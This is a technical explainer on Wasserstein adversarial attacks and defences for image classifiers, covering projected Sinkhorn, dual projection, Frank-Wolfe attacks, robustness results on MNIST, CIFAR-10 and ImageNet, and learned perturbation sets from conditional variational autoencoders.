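**Columns.** Ordinary Sinkhorn iteration rescales each column to a known target. In a projection the target is the unknown pixel z_j. Let s_j = Σ_i exp(α_i) exp(−ψC_ij − 1), which is the sum of column j before its own factor exp(β_j) multiplies it. Setting the derivative with respect to β_j to zero gives

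w_j − β_j/λ = exp(β_j) · s_j

The left side is z_j and the right side is the mass arriving at pixel j, so the equation requires the two to match. Because β_j appears both inside and outside an exponential, ordinary algebra can't isolate it. The Lambert W function can, since it is defined as the inverse of t·exp(t):

β_j = λw_j − W(λ s_j exp(λw_j))

Combining this with z_j = w_j − β_j/λ gives a new pixel value of W(λ s_j exp(λw_j))/λ, which is always positive, even if the gradient step made w_j negative.

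**Budget.** No formula gives the best ψ directly, so the algorithm takes one Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of g to estimate where the maximum lies:

ψ ← ψ + t · (Σ_ij Π_ij C_ij − ε) / Σ_ij Π_ij C_ij²

If the current plan's transport cost is above the limit, ψ rises, which shrinks exp(−ψC_ij) most for the longest moves. If the cost is below the limit, ψ falls. The step size t starts at 1 and halves until the new ψ is not negative.

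When the three sets of variables stop changing, the algorithm returns w − β/λ as the projected image. On CIFAR-10 this usually takes 30 to 40 rounds.

### What the entropy term costs

The result is an approximate projection. Suppose a gradient step takes the two-pixel image (0.75, 0.25) to (0.45, 0.55), which is 0.3 away, and the radius is 0.1. The exact projection moves 0.1 of the mass to the right and gives (0.65, 0.35). With λ = 1, the three updates converge to ψ of about 2.48 and β of about (−0.225, 0.225), which give the image (0.675, 0.325). The transport plan moves 0.087 of the mass to the right and 0.013 to the left. These moves total 0.1, the full radius, but partly cancel out, so the new image is only 0.075 from the original.

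As Wong and colleagues point out, the approximation affects only which point of the ball the algorithm returns. If a transport plan meets the constraints, its image is inside the ball, so any misclassified image the algorithm finds is a valid Wasserstein adversarial example (ignoring the later clipping of pixel values). But the attack changes the image less than the budget allows, so a failed attack is weak evidence that no adversarial example exists.

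A larger λ reduces the waste. In the two-pixel example, the leftward flow nearly disappears at λ = 10. Real images need a much larger λ, because normalised pixels are small and the squared error shrinks faster than the entropy term as pixel values fall. Wong and colleagues use λ = 1,000 for MNIST and 3,000 for CIFAR-10.

### Local transport plans

The dual has few unknowns, but every update sums over all pairs of pixels. Each round takes eight operations on n by n tables, compared with two for ordinary Sinkhorn iteration. Wong and colleagues reduce this computation by limiting each move to a 5 by 5 window.

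The window leaves at most 25 destinations per pixel. In general, a k by k window reduces the work per round from the order of n² to the order of nk². An MNIST plan shrinks from 614,656 entries to 19,600, and a plan for one CIFAR-10 channel from 1,048,576 to 25,600. The cost matrix shrinks further, to a single 5 by 5 table for the whole image, because a move of two pixels to the left costs the same wherever it starts. The sums have the same structure as a convolution, the sliding-window operation in image classifiers, so the same fast software can compute them.

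One round for a batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images took about 0.02 seconds on a Titan X graphics card, so a full projection took 0.6 to 0.8 seconds. At 50 attack steps per image, the projections for one pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take roughly four to six hours. This is much slower than norm-ball projection, which adds almost nothing to training time, but it is fast enough to make adversarial training feasible. Hu and colleagues timed the original attack on the MNIST test set at 34 minutes on a single card.

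Wong and colleagues use straight-line distance as the cost. They note that for this cost, another formula for the Wasserstein distance (Kantorovich duality) would allow a faster method, but they kept projected Sinkhorn because it also works with other costs, such as squared distance.

### The experiments

The attack is PGD with the sign step used for l_infinity balls. Wong and colleagues start with a small ball and enlarge it until the classifier fails. On MNIST the radius starts at 0.3 and grows by 10% every ten steps, up to about 2. On CIFAR-10 it starts at 0.001 and grows by 17% at a time, up to 0.53. A single run finds the radius at which the classifier fails on each image, and therefore the model's accuracy at every radius in the range.

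They tested four models on MNIST:

- a small convolutional network with ordinary training (98.90% accuracy on clean images)
- a network that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying it (98.73%)
- a network with certified robustness to l_infinity changes of up to 0.1 (98.20%)
- a network adversarially trained against the Wasserstein attack (96.95%)

The attack fooled the ordinary network on half the digits at radius 0.5 and on 94% at radius 1. Rounding the pixels helped only slightly, although it is often an effective defence against l_infinity attacks on MNIST. Nearly every MNIST pixel is close to 0 or 1, so rounding restores the original value after a change of 0.3. A Wasserstein attacker can move all of a white pixel's mass into the black pixel beside it, which rounding doesn't undo.

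The certified network was considerably harder to fool than the ordinary network or the one with rounding, even though its training had not involved Wasserstein attacks. The adversarially trained network did best, and was the only one of the four whose accuracy the attack could not reduce to zero. For one handwritten 5, the breaking radius was 0.53 for the ordinary network, 0.44 with rounding, 0.78 for the certified network and 0.86 for the adversarially trained one.

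The CIFAR-10 experiments used three models. The ordinary and adversarially trained models were both ResNet-18 networks, a standard 18-layer design. The certified model was a smaller network with guaranteed robustness to l_infinity changes of up to 2/255.

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.7% | 3% |
| Certified for l_infinity | 66.3% | 61% |
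| Adversarially trained on Wasserstein attacks | 80.7% | 76% |

The two robust models each lose about five percentage points of accuracy under attack. Most of the difference between them exists before the attack, because the certified model misclassifies a third of clean images. (A caption in Wong's thesis describes the certified model as the more robust of the two, which these figures contradict.) Adversarial training also reduces clean accuracy, by 14 points compared with the ordinary network.

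These figures are loose upper bounds on robust accuracy, since attacks published in 2020 by Hu and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues reduce accuracy much further at the same or smaller radii. Wong and colleagues also had no certificates to compare with the figures, because the certification methods they considered start with a range for each pixel, and even a small Wasserstein ball lets any single pixel take nearly any value.

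### Training with a growing radius

Adversarial training also used attacks with a growing radius. The radius for each training image grows every five steps, starting at 0.1 and growing by 40% on MNIST, and starting at 0.01 and growing by 50% on CIFAR-10. The attack stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, or after 50 steps, when the radius has reached about 2.1 on MNIST and 0.38 on CIFAR-10. The network then trains on the resulting image.

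Wong and colleagues chose this scheme because of what they call a robustness cliff. A model trained at one fixed radius may be robust at that radius but lose accuracy sharply when the attack radius is slightly larger. Training at a larger fixed radius can do harm, because for some images a large ball contains changes that no classifier could reasonably withstand. With a growing radius, images that are easy to attack contribute smaller changes than images the network already handles well. The scheme also saves time, because many attacks end early.

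Training this way uses weaker attacks than standard adversarial training, which looks for the image with the highest loss in the whole ball. The search ends at the first misclassified image, which may be only just across the decision boundary. Wong and colleagues describe the training attack as a scaled-down version of the one they use for testing.

### The shape of the changes

In the examples that Wong and colleagues show, the Wasserstein attack's changes follow the content of the image. An l_infinity attack on a digit scatters grey specks over the empty background, while the Wasserstein attack alters the stroke and its surroundings. On MNIST, this follows largely from the definition. Black pixels have no mass to move, so every change has to start at the stroke, and mass can't move far with a 5 by 5 window.

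On CIFAR-10 the changes also trace the outlines of objects, even though almost every pixel has mass to move. Wong and colleagues took this as a sign that the threat model produces semantically meaningful changes. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the entropy term, because their own attacks with little or no entropy changed only a few scattered pixels. Their explanation is plausible, since the entropy term slightly blurs the image by making each pixel share mass with its neighbours. Blurring changes an image at its edges but not in flat areas.

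### Window size and λ

Wong and colleagues tested on MNIST how much the attack depends on their settings. Windows of 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 pixels gave similar results, as one would expect when long moves have a high transport cost. With a 3 by 3 window, the attack couldn't lower accuracy below 2.8% on the ordinary network or 41% on the certified one. Mass can move at most one diagonal step in that window, so no plan can have a transport cost above 1.41, and increasing the radius beyond that doesn't help the attacker.

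The value of λ mattered much more. They attacked an example digit with five values of λ and with transport costs equal to the pixel distance raised to a power p, for p from 1 to 5. The table gives the radius at which each attack succeeded.

| Power p | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 | λ = 500 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none found | none found | 1.83 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 2 | none found | none found | none found | 1.04 | 0.71 |
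| 3 | none found | none found | none found | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| 4 | none found | none found | none found | 1.25 | 0.53 |
| 5 | none found | none found | none found | 1.25 | 0.71 |

At low λ, the projection blurs the digit so heavily that the attack finds no adversarial examples. Raising p makes the changed images look blockier, but at λ = 1,000 it has no consistent effect on the radius.

The first row uses the same cost as the main experiments. With the same classifier and ball, increasing λ from 100 to 1,000 cuts the breaking radius to less than a third. The radius is still falling at λ = 1,000, the setting used for all the MNIST results, so those results probably overstate how much change it takes to fool a network. Wu and colleagues found that raising λ further strengthened the attack, but the calculation soon failed with numerical overflow.

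## Stronger attacks and what they revealed

Wu and colleagues measured how far projected Sinkhorn falls short of an exact projection on a problem with a known answer. They took two random 20 by 20 images, a and b, whose exact Wasserstein distance is 0.797, and projected b onto the ball of radius 0.5 around a. An exact projection lands on the edge of the ball, at distance 0.5, but projected Sinkhorn returned a point at distance 0.267. Reducing the entropy term raised this to 0.402 and then 0.437, but reaching 0.437 took 205 rounds instead of 28, and the calculation failed when the term was reduced further.

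They then repeated the test with radius 1. Here b is already inside the ball, so the projection should leave it unchanged, but Projected Sinkhorn moved it to distances between 0.356 and 0.555.

The entropy term causes this error because it penalises the plan that keeps all the mass in place and so leaves the image unchanged. After a small gradient step, the entropy term outweighs the tiny squared distance in the objective, and each projection pulls the image back towards the original. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that the attack barely lowered accuracy with a step size of 0.01 and made progress only with steps of 0.1 or more. The problem gets worse as images get larger. The best value of λ that still ran was 1,500 on MNIST, 10,000 on CIFAR-10 and 200,000 on ImageNet.

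On 100 MNIST digits with a radius of 0.5, the original attack produced images at an average distance of only 0.11 from the unmodified digits, about a fifth of the distance allowed.

### Searching over transport plans

Wu and colleagues replaced the search over images with a search over transport plans. A plan already determines an image, because column j sums to the new value of pixel j. The attack becomes:

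maximise loss(column sums of Π, y) over all Π with no negative entries, subject to

- row i of Π sums to x_i
- Σ_ij Π_ij C_ij ≤ δ

where δ is the radius times the image's total mass. The gradient for the entry Π_ij is simply the gradient for pixel j, wherever the mass comes from. A gradient step turns the plan into a table G that usually breaks the constraints, and the projection has to find the nearest valid plan.

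The budget is the only constraint that links the rows of the plan. If we replace it with a penalty weight ψ on transport cost, as in projected Sinkhorn, each row can be solved separately. For each row i of G − ψC, the algorithm finds the nearest vector of non-negative numbers that sums to x_i by subtracting the same amount from every entry and setting negative results to zero. Sorting the entries makes it possible to compute that amount directly.

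That leaves one unknown, ψ. If the resulting plan exceeds the limit δ, ψ is too low, and otherwise it is high enough. The algorithm finds the right value by bisection, starting with a range that must contain it and repeatedly halving that range. In practice, 15 halvings were enough. Wu and colleagues call the method dual projection.

The two-pixel image (0.75, 0.25) from the previous section shows how it works. The radius is 0.1, and the initial plan leaves all mass in place. If a gradient step adds 0.3 to everything that arrives at the second pixel, the rows of G become (0.75, 0.3) and (0, 0.55). With ψ = 0, the first row projects to (0.6, 0.15), which moves 0.15 and exceeds the radius. With ψ = 0.1, it projects to (0.65, 0.1), which moves exactly 0.1. The second row projects to (0, 0.25), so no mass moves to the first pixel. The new image is (0.65, 0.35), the exact answer that projected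 Sinkhorn did not find.

Dual projection is also faster. Projected Sinkhorn needed 33 to 116 rounds on average, depending on the data set and settings, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 each round took five to seven times as long as a round of dual projection. Evaluating the Lambert W function for every pixel took about a quarter of that time.

### The Frank-Wolfe variant

The second attack avoids projection by using the 1956 Frank-Wolfe method. At step t, the method treats the loss as linear, finds the valid plan that would raise it most, and blends that plan into the current one with weight 2/(t + 1). The set of valid plans is convex, so every blend is also valid.

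Finding the best plan again reduces to finding a multiplier ψ, which sets how heavily transport cost counts against gain. For a given ψ, all the mass at a pixel goes to the destination with the best trade-off between the two. Ties between destinations make this difficult. In an example from Wu and colleagues, all the mass sits in one pixel and the budget allows half of it to move. At the correct ψ, staying and moving are equally good, so ψ alone doesn't determine how much mass should move, and a tiny rounding error can move all of it and exceed the budget.

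They therefore add a small entropy term, which splits the mass smoothly between nearly equal destinations. Unlike in projected Sinkhorn, a small entropy term doesn't slow the algorithm down. Each round takes a third to a half as long as dual projection, and there is no step size to tune. The resulting attack is usually slightly weaker.

### How much accuracy the better attacks removed

Wu and colleagues attacked the same ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Wong and colleagues had used. The table gives its accuracy at five radii.

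| Attack | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn, original λ of 3,000 | 93.0% | 91.3% | 89.5% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Projected Sinkhorn, λ of 10,000 | 89.9% | 84.5% | 78.3% | 71.9% | 65.6% |
| Frank-Wolfe | 33.5% | 13.6% | 7.2% | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| Dual projection | 30.3% | 10.5% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 3.4% |

The 2019 attack needed a radius of 0.1 to reduce accuracy to 3%. That is twenty times the radius of 0.005, at which an attacker can move only half a percent of the image's mass by one pixel.

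The comparison gave the older attack, projected Sinkhorn, an advantage. Wu and colleagues corrected their own images to keep every pixel in the valid range, which weakens an attack, but they had no efficient way to do the same for projected Sinkhorn. Even so, accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.3 was 1.4% under dual projection and 78.0% under projected Sinkhorn with its original setting.

They also produced the first Wasserstein adversarial examples for ImageNet. A full transport plan for one photograph would have more than 20 billion entries, so the 5 by 5 window is essential. On 100 validation images, a standard ResNet-50 had 72% accuracy. Dual projection reduced this to 9% at radius 0.001 and 7% at 0.005, compared with 61% and 38% for the best setting of projected Sinkhorn. Chance can't plausibly explain gaps this large, even in such a small sample.

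### Why the changes had followed the shapes of objects

The accurate attacks moved only a few scattered pixels, instead of tracing the outlines of objects as the 2019 attack had.

To test whether entropy was responsible, Wu and colleagues varied only the entropy weight in their Frank-Wolfe attack. With a weight of 0.001, the changes were sparse. As they raised the weight, up to 10 in some examples, the outlines reappeared. With a large weight, neighbouring pixels exchange mass. These exchanges cancel out where the pixels are equally bright, but at an edge more mass flows from the bright side to the dark side than back.

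It makes sense that an accurate attack is sparse. For small changes, moving a unit of mass from one pixel to another raises the loss by the difference between the gradients at the two pixels and uses up budget equal to the distance between them. The attack therefore does best by putting its whole budget into the few moves that raise the loss most per unit of distance. Before Wu and colleagues corrected the pixel range, their attack on MNIST piled so much mass into single pixels that one reached 4.1 times the brightness of white.

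Attacks on l_1 balls, which also limit the total change to an image, behave in the same way. In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025), changing at most a few pixels made a classifier label a CIFAR-10 deer as a bird. The attacks behave alike because every Wasserstein ball lies inside an l_1 ball of twice its radius.

This undermines one argument that the Wasserstein threat model is more natural, because the outlines came from the solver's approximation. The ball contains both smooth, shape-following changes and the scattered ones, and a model that is robust over the whole ball has to withstand both. The geometric argument, that Wasserstein distance grows steadily with the size of a shift, is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the solver.

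Sparse changes may not be necessary for success, though. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited how far l_1 attacks could change any single pixel value. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and data set, a limit of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success, while the largest single change fell by a median of 80%. If Wasserstein attacks are similar, an attacker could spread the changes out with little loss of success. But the threat model would need an explicit limit, because the Wasserstein ball doesn't impose one.

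### Larger steps with the old projection

Hu and colleagues at Microsoft strengthened the attack while keeping the entropy-based projection. Constraining the pixel range raised the time to attack the MNIST test set from 34 to 78 minutes, but starting each projection from the previous solution reduced it to 38.

Most of the improvement came from two changes to the gradient step. Hu and colleagues replaced the sign step with steepest descent in the l_2 norm, which keeps the relative sizes of the gradients and so puts more of the budget into the pixels that most affect the loss. If the gradients at three pixels are 0.8, −0.1 and 0.05, a sign step changes all three by the same amount, but an l_2 step changes the first pixel eight times as much as the second and sixteen times as much as the third.

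The other change was a much larger step, which can alter a single pixel by up to 6% of the image's total mass. Hu and colleagues chose this size by experiment. Based on the analysis by Wu and colleagues, the larger step may help because it takes the image far from the original, so the squared distance is no longer small compared with the entropy term.

The average radius needed to fool an ordinary MNIST network was 0.46 with the new projection alone and 0.135 with the new steps as well.

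Hu and colleagues then attacked the CIFAR-10 model that Wong and colleagues had adversarially trained. They label each radius by multiplying it by the number of pixels, so a label of 100 means a radius of about 0.1 if they count 1,024 pixels per image, or about 0.03 if they count each colour value separately.

| Attack on the 2019 defended model | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
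| Original attack | 82% | 82% | 82% | 81% | 80% |
| With larger steps | 80% | 70% | 55% | 23% | 1% |
| With larger steps and l_2 descent | 68% | 35% | 20% | 9% | 1% |

The original attack hardly affected this model even at label 500, where the improved one left almost nothing.

### Retesting and retraining the defences

The 2019 defence did even worse on MNIST. Wu and colleagues tested the adversarially trained network that Wong and colleagues had released. At radius 0.1, it kept 95.0% accuracy under projected Sinkhorn but only 1.1% under dual projection, while an undefended network kept 63.4% under dual projection. Adversarial training had made the network much easier to fool with the stronger attack, and Wu and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to the weaker one. On CIFAR-10 the training gave some protection, as the next table shows.

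Wu and colleagues trained new models with the Frank-Wolfe attack at a fixed radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.005 on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under projected Sinkhorn, dual projection and Frank-Wolfe, with the last two corrected for the pixel range.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Test radius | Lowest accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.9% | 0.5 | 0.0% |
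| MNIST, 2019 defence | 97.3% | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| MNIST, trained with Frank-Wolfe | 95.8% | 0.5 | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.8% | 0.005 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2019 defence | 81.7% | 0.005 | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with Frank-Wolfe | 82.6% | 0.005 | 56.8% |

So training with better attacks produced better defences, with little or no extra loss of clean accuracy compared with the 2019 models. But training collapsed when Wu and colleagues tried a radius of 0.4 or 0.5 on MNIST.

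Hu and colleagues also trained new models, with a radius that grew from 0.1 to 10. Clean accuracy was 92.8% on MNIST and 84.4% on CIFAR-10. Under the group's own attack at label 100, accuracy was 81% on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10, compared with 39% and 20% for the 2019 models.

In their CIFAR-10 result, accuracy falls to 43% at label 200 and stays there up to label 1,600. An attacker with eight times the budget should be able to do considerably more damage, so the attack probably failed to use the extra budget. The true robust accuracy at the larger radii is likely lower.

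The MNIST figure is doubtful for a similar reason. The attack by Hu and colleagues left the 2019 network with 39% accuracy at a radius of about 0.13, while dual projection had already reduced it to 1.1% at a smaller radius of 0.1. Dual projection might also lower the accuracy of their retrained network much more than they measured.

People who propose a new threat model tend to write a single attack for it, then use that attack both to train a defence and to test it. The defence therefore looks more robust than it is until others build stronger attacks, which took about a year for the Wasserstein ball. The 2019 paper correctly measured 76% accuracy under projected Sinkhorn at radius 0.1, but this was weak evidence of robustness to other perturbations in the ball.

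Small details of an attack can greatly affect its success rate, even for a familiar set such as the l_1 ball. Shirian and colleagues compared attacks that respected their limit on single pixel values at every step with attacks that clipped the finished image. The first kind had a success rate up to 88 percentage points higher. A researcher who tried only clipping could easily have concluded from the failed attacks that the model was robust.

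### Wasserstein attacks since 2020

The 2020 attacks still appear to be the strongest for the ball that Wong and colleagues defined. Bezirganyan (2023), in *Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?*, compared them on photographs from ten ImageNet classes and knew of no earlier comparison. The Frank-Wolfe attack fooled the network considerably more often at the same nominal radius. Part of this gap may come from how the radius is measured, since Hu and colleagues add up the distances of the three colour channels. The attack by Hu and colleagues was faster, taking 329 seconds per batch rather than 902. Bezirganyan also found that, at the large radius of 0.32, it changed some images very noticeably and left others almost indistinguishable from the originals.

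AutoAttack is a shared test for norm-ball robustness, but the Wasserstein ball seems to have no equivalent. Wu et al. and Hu et al. each tested their retrained models with their own attacks and the 2019 attack. Published accuracies for Wasserstein-trained models are therefore probably looser upper bounds on true robust accuracy than those on RobustBench.

Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, extended the idea to classifiers of heartbeat recordings, again using approximate methods. The one-dimensional formula lets them reach the Wasserstein ball by gradient descent on the distance itself, although they note that this may not find the exact projection. They first clip the signal to an l_infinity ball to restrict the search. On two of the three data sets they show, loosening the l_infinity limit beyond a certain point did not improve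 the attack's success, or even reduced it. Because a looser limit only gives the attacker more options, any reduction must come from the search failing to find the best attack.

Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2025), in *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization*, returned to entropy regularisation. Their attack gives all the images a shared budget, and the entropy term helps avoid wasting it on images the model already misclassifies. But their transport cost is the same however far the mass moves, which reduces the Wasserstein distance to l_1. They tested the attack on linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits and compared it only with the single-step fast gradient sign method, so the results don't show how it would compare with dual projection on a deep network.

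Much of the other recent work on Wasserstein attacks concerns shifts in the data distribution. The attack by Le and colleagues collects several altered versions of each example and optimises how much of the example's probability to move to each one. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) trains against a budget shared across each batch of images, and *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) looks for the smallest shift of a whole data set that gives chosen features a target average. None of these methods searches the pixel-mass ball, so we can't use their results to judge how robust the models of 2019 and 2020 are.

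## Learning a perturbation set from examples

No simple inequality describes a change such as fog or dimmer light, but examples are easy to collect. You can photograph a room twice under different lighting, or use software to add fog to any picture. Wong and Kolter therefore learn the perturbation set from pairs (x, x̃), where x is an original image and x̃ a changed version of it. The pairs don't have to come from an attack.

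They use a generator g, a function that takes an image x and a latent code z and outputs a changed image. The latent code is a list of numbers that specifies the change. The learned set contains every output whose code is short enough:

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

For a simple change, one could write g by hand. If z is a single number between −1 and 1, and g rotates the image by 45z degrees, then S(x) contains all rotations of x by up to 45 degrees. For fog or lighting, g is a neural network, and the code z may have hundreds of numbers whose meaning is learned during training.

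This definition still uses a norm ball, but the ball limits the latent code z instead of the pixels. PGD therefore works almost unchanged, with each step updating z. If z leaves the ball, a single multiplication shortens it to length ε. Testing whether a given image belongs to S(x) is harder, because it requires searching for a code that produces the image.

A probabilistic version draws z from a distribution confined to the ball, then draws an image from a distribution centred on g(z, x).

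### Two criteria for a learned set

A norm ball contains every change it describes by definition, but a generator may fail to reproduce real changes or may produce images unlike any in the data. Wong and Kolter define two criteria for checking a learned set against a pair (x, x̃).

The necessary subset property requires the set to contain a close approximation of the real changed image. S(x) has this property with approximation error δ if some x′ in S(x) satisfies

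d(x′, x̃) ≤ δ

where d is a distance such as mean squared error. This criterion matters for worst-case attacks. If the set leaves out real snow, a model can withstand every attack within the set and still fail in snow.

The sufficient likelihood property requires the probabilistic version to give the real changed image a high probability. The set has this property at level L if

E[p(x̃ | z, x)] ≥ L

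where the expectation is over random codes in the ball. This criterion matters for data augmentation, which means training on randomly changed copies of the images. There, typical outputs matter more than extreme ones.

In a blog post on the method, Locus Lab, Kolter's research group, points out that the set of all possible images has the necessary subset property with zero error. The group therefore relies on sufficient likelihood to limit the size of the set, but this limit is rather weak. Suppose half the codes in the ball reproduce x̃ accurately and the other half produce static. An attacker needs only one of the codes that produce static, yet including them all only halves the expected likelihood. Its logarithm falls by just 0.69, which is small because log-likelihoods for a CIFAR-10 image under this model run into the thousands.

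Both criteria compare the set with examples of real changes and don't refer to labels, so they don't test whether the set's other members keep the label of x.

### The conditional variational autoencoder

Wong and Kolter learn g with a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which consists of three networks:

- The encoder takes both x and x̃ and outputs a mean μ_e and a standard deviation σ_e for each number in the latent code. Together these describe a normal distribution over codes that could account for the change.
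- The prior network takes only x and outputs its own mean μ_p and standard deviation σ_p. This distribution covers the codes that are plausible for x when the change is unknown.
- The decoder is the generator g, which takes x and a code z and outputs an image.

At each training step, the CVAE draws a code z = μ_e + u·σ_e, where u is a list of standard normal random numbers, and decodes it. Training adjusts all three networks to maximise

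E[log p(x̃ | z, x)] − KL(encoder ‖ prior)

which is a lower bound on log p(x̃ | x), the log-probability of the changed image given the original. The decoder's distribution is normal with variance 1 around g(z, x), so the first term is −½‖x̃ − g(z, x)‖² minus a constant. Maximising it makes the decoded image match x̃.

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the encoder's distribution differs from the prior's and is zero when they are identical. For each latent number it equals

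½(s + d² − 1 − log s)

where s = σ_e²/σ_p² is the ratio of the two variances, and d = (μ_e − μ_p)/σ_p is the distance between the means in units of the prior's standard deviation.

The encoder needs x̃ as an input, but an attacker who starts from x has no x̃, so the perturbation set can use only the prior network and the decoder. The KL divergence term matters because a small value keeps the codes for real changes close to those the prior network predicts.

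The ball is therefore centred on the prior's mean and scaled by its standard deviation:

z = μ_p + u·σ_p, with ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε

Suppose the code is a single number and the radius is 3. If the prior network outputs a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for one image, z can range from 0.5 to 3.5. If it outputs a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1 for another, z can range from −4 to 2. For every image, u ranges from −3 to 3.

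Variational autoencoders often produce blurry images, but this is less of a problem here because the decoder receives the original image and only has to learn how to change it. Wong and Kolter also prefer the CVAE to a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator against a second network that is trained to distinguish the generator's outputs from real images. GAN training is often unstable, and the two theorems below apply only to the CVAE.

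Unlike a norm ball, a learned set doesn't have to contain x. If every training pair matches a clean image with a corrupted one, the training objective doesn't require a code that leaves the image unchanged.

### Why the ball contains a good reconstruction

Theorem 1 shows that a well-trained CVAE has the necessary subset property. Proving this is difficult because training measures reconstruction with codes from the encoder, while the perturbation set uses codes from a ball around the prior's mean.

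Let E be an upper bound on the squared reconstruction error, summed over all m pixel values and averaged over codes from the encoder. In the paper, E is −2R − m·log(2π), where R is a lower bound on the first training term. Suppose also that latent number i contributes at most ½K_i to the KL divergence, so the total is at most ½ΣK_i. The paper's appendix omits the ½ from this assumption, but the ½ is necessary in the proof to cancel the ½ in the KL formula.

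Next, choose a probability 1 − α, and let r be the radius of the ball around zero that contains this share of a standard normal distribution with as many dimensions as the latent code. Theorem 1 states that some code within radius ε of the prior's mean has a squared reconstruction error of at most δ, where

ε = B·r + √(ΣK_i)

δ = E/(1 − α)

B limits how much wider the encoder's distribution can be than the prior's. It equals the square root of the larger solution t of t − log t = K + 1, where K is the largest K_i.

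The proof has four steps:

1. Draw codes z = μ_e + u·σ_e from the encoder. Their average squared error is at most E.
2. Consider only the draws with ‖u‖ ≤ r, which have total probability 1 − α. If all of them had an error above E/(1 − α), they alone would raise the average above E. So at least one has an error of at most E/(1 − α).
3. Measure that code's distance from the prior's mean in the prior's units. This gives (z − μ_p)/σ_p = u·σ_e/σ_p + (μ_e − μ_p)/σ_p.
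4. The KL limit means that s − 1 − log s and d² add up to at most K_i for each latent number. Neither can be negative, so each is at most K_i. The limit on d² keeps the length of (μ_e − μ_p)/σ_p below √(ΣK_i). The limit on s keeps σ_e/σ_p below B, so the length of u·σ_e/σ_p is at most B·r. Adding the two lengths gives ε.

The table works through the bound for a code with two numbers and an average squared error of E = 0.02.

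| KL divergence per latent number | Share 1 − α | r | Radius ε | Error bound δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 1.18 | 1.90 | 0.040 |
| 0.05 | 90% | 2.15 | 3.09 | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 99% | 3.03 | 4.18 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 2.15 | 5.22 | 0.022 |

In the top row, K_i is 0.1 for both numbers, so t is 1.516 and B is 1.23. The radius is 1.23 × 1.18 + √0.2 = 1.90. A larger radius gives a tighter error bound, but the gain is small after 90%. Increasing the KL divergence tenfold raises the radius from 3.09 to 5.22 without improving the error bound.

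Theorem 2 concerns sufficient likelihood. It bounds the average squared error when u comes from a standard normal distribution cut off at radius r:

average squared error ≤ E·H/(1 − α)

Because the decoder's distribution is normal, an upper bound on the average squared error also gives a lower bound on the expected likelihood. The factor H is the largest ratio of the prior's density to the encoder's within the ball, or an upper bound on that ratio. It compensates for codes that are common under the prior but rare under the encoder, since the decoder received few of them during training.

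### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 2 is very loose because H grows exponentially. For example, suppose one latent number has standard deviation 1 under both distributions, and the encoder's mean is one unit above the prior's. Three units below the prior's mean, the prior's density is e^3.5, or about 33, times the encoder's. Six units below, the ratio is 665. The proof bounds each latent number separately and multiplies the results, so ten such numbers with a radius of 3 give a factor above 10^15. Wong and Kolter defend some gap between the two theorems, since a set whose average member closely matched one particular x̃ would have little variety. But we can learn almost nothing about real samples from a bound with a factor this large, so they also measure the average error directly.

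Theorem 1 is also weaker in practice than it looks. As the reconstruction error and the KL divergence approach zero, ε approaches r and δ approaches zero, but according to a footnote in the paper, real autoencoders may not reach these limits. If an image has several changed versions, no autoencoder can bring both the reconstruction error and the KL divergence to zero. With a KL divergence of zero, the code carries no information about x̃, so the decoder can't reliably reproduce the right version. To distinguish twelve equally likely corruptions without error, the average KL divergence must be at least log 12, or about 2.5.

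The CVAE that Wong and Kolter trained on CIFAR-10 corruptions has about 500 latent dimensions and an average KL divergence of 69.3. In 500 dimensions, a ball needs a radius r of about 22 to contain half of a standard normal distribution. Even with B at its minimum of 1, Theorem 1 requires a radius ε of about 22 + √138.6 = 34, but they used 28. A smaller r would bring ε down to 28, but the ball would then contain so little of the distribution that the error bound would be useless. The evidence for this set is therefore empirical. For each test pair, Wong and Kolter run PGD in the latent space, starting from the encoder's mean, to find the code that best reproduces x̃.

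On CIFAR-10, this search gives a mean squared error of about 0.005. Over 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, that corresponds to an l_2 distance of about 3.9, while the standard l_2 radius for attacks is 0.5. Locus Lab argues that the worst loss over the learned set bounds the worst loss over the observed changes from above. This holds only if the classifier gives similar outputs for x̃ and its nearest approximation, and ordinary classifiers' predictions often change over much shorter distances.

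Neither theorem limits how far the worst member of the set can be from the real changed images. Wong and Kolter show why with a spike function, which can be thought of as the reconstruction error for a single latent number. The function is zero except between −1/a² and 1/a², where it rises linearly to a height of a and falls again. The area under the spike is 1/a, so its average under a standard normal distribution is less than 1/a. With a = 1,000, the average is below 0.001 but the peak is 1,000. An attacker could therefore find a very large error even after training has made the average small.

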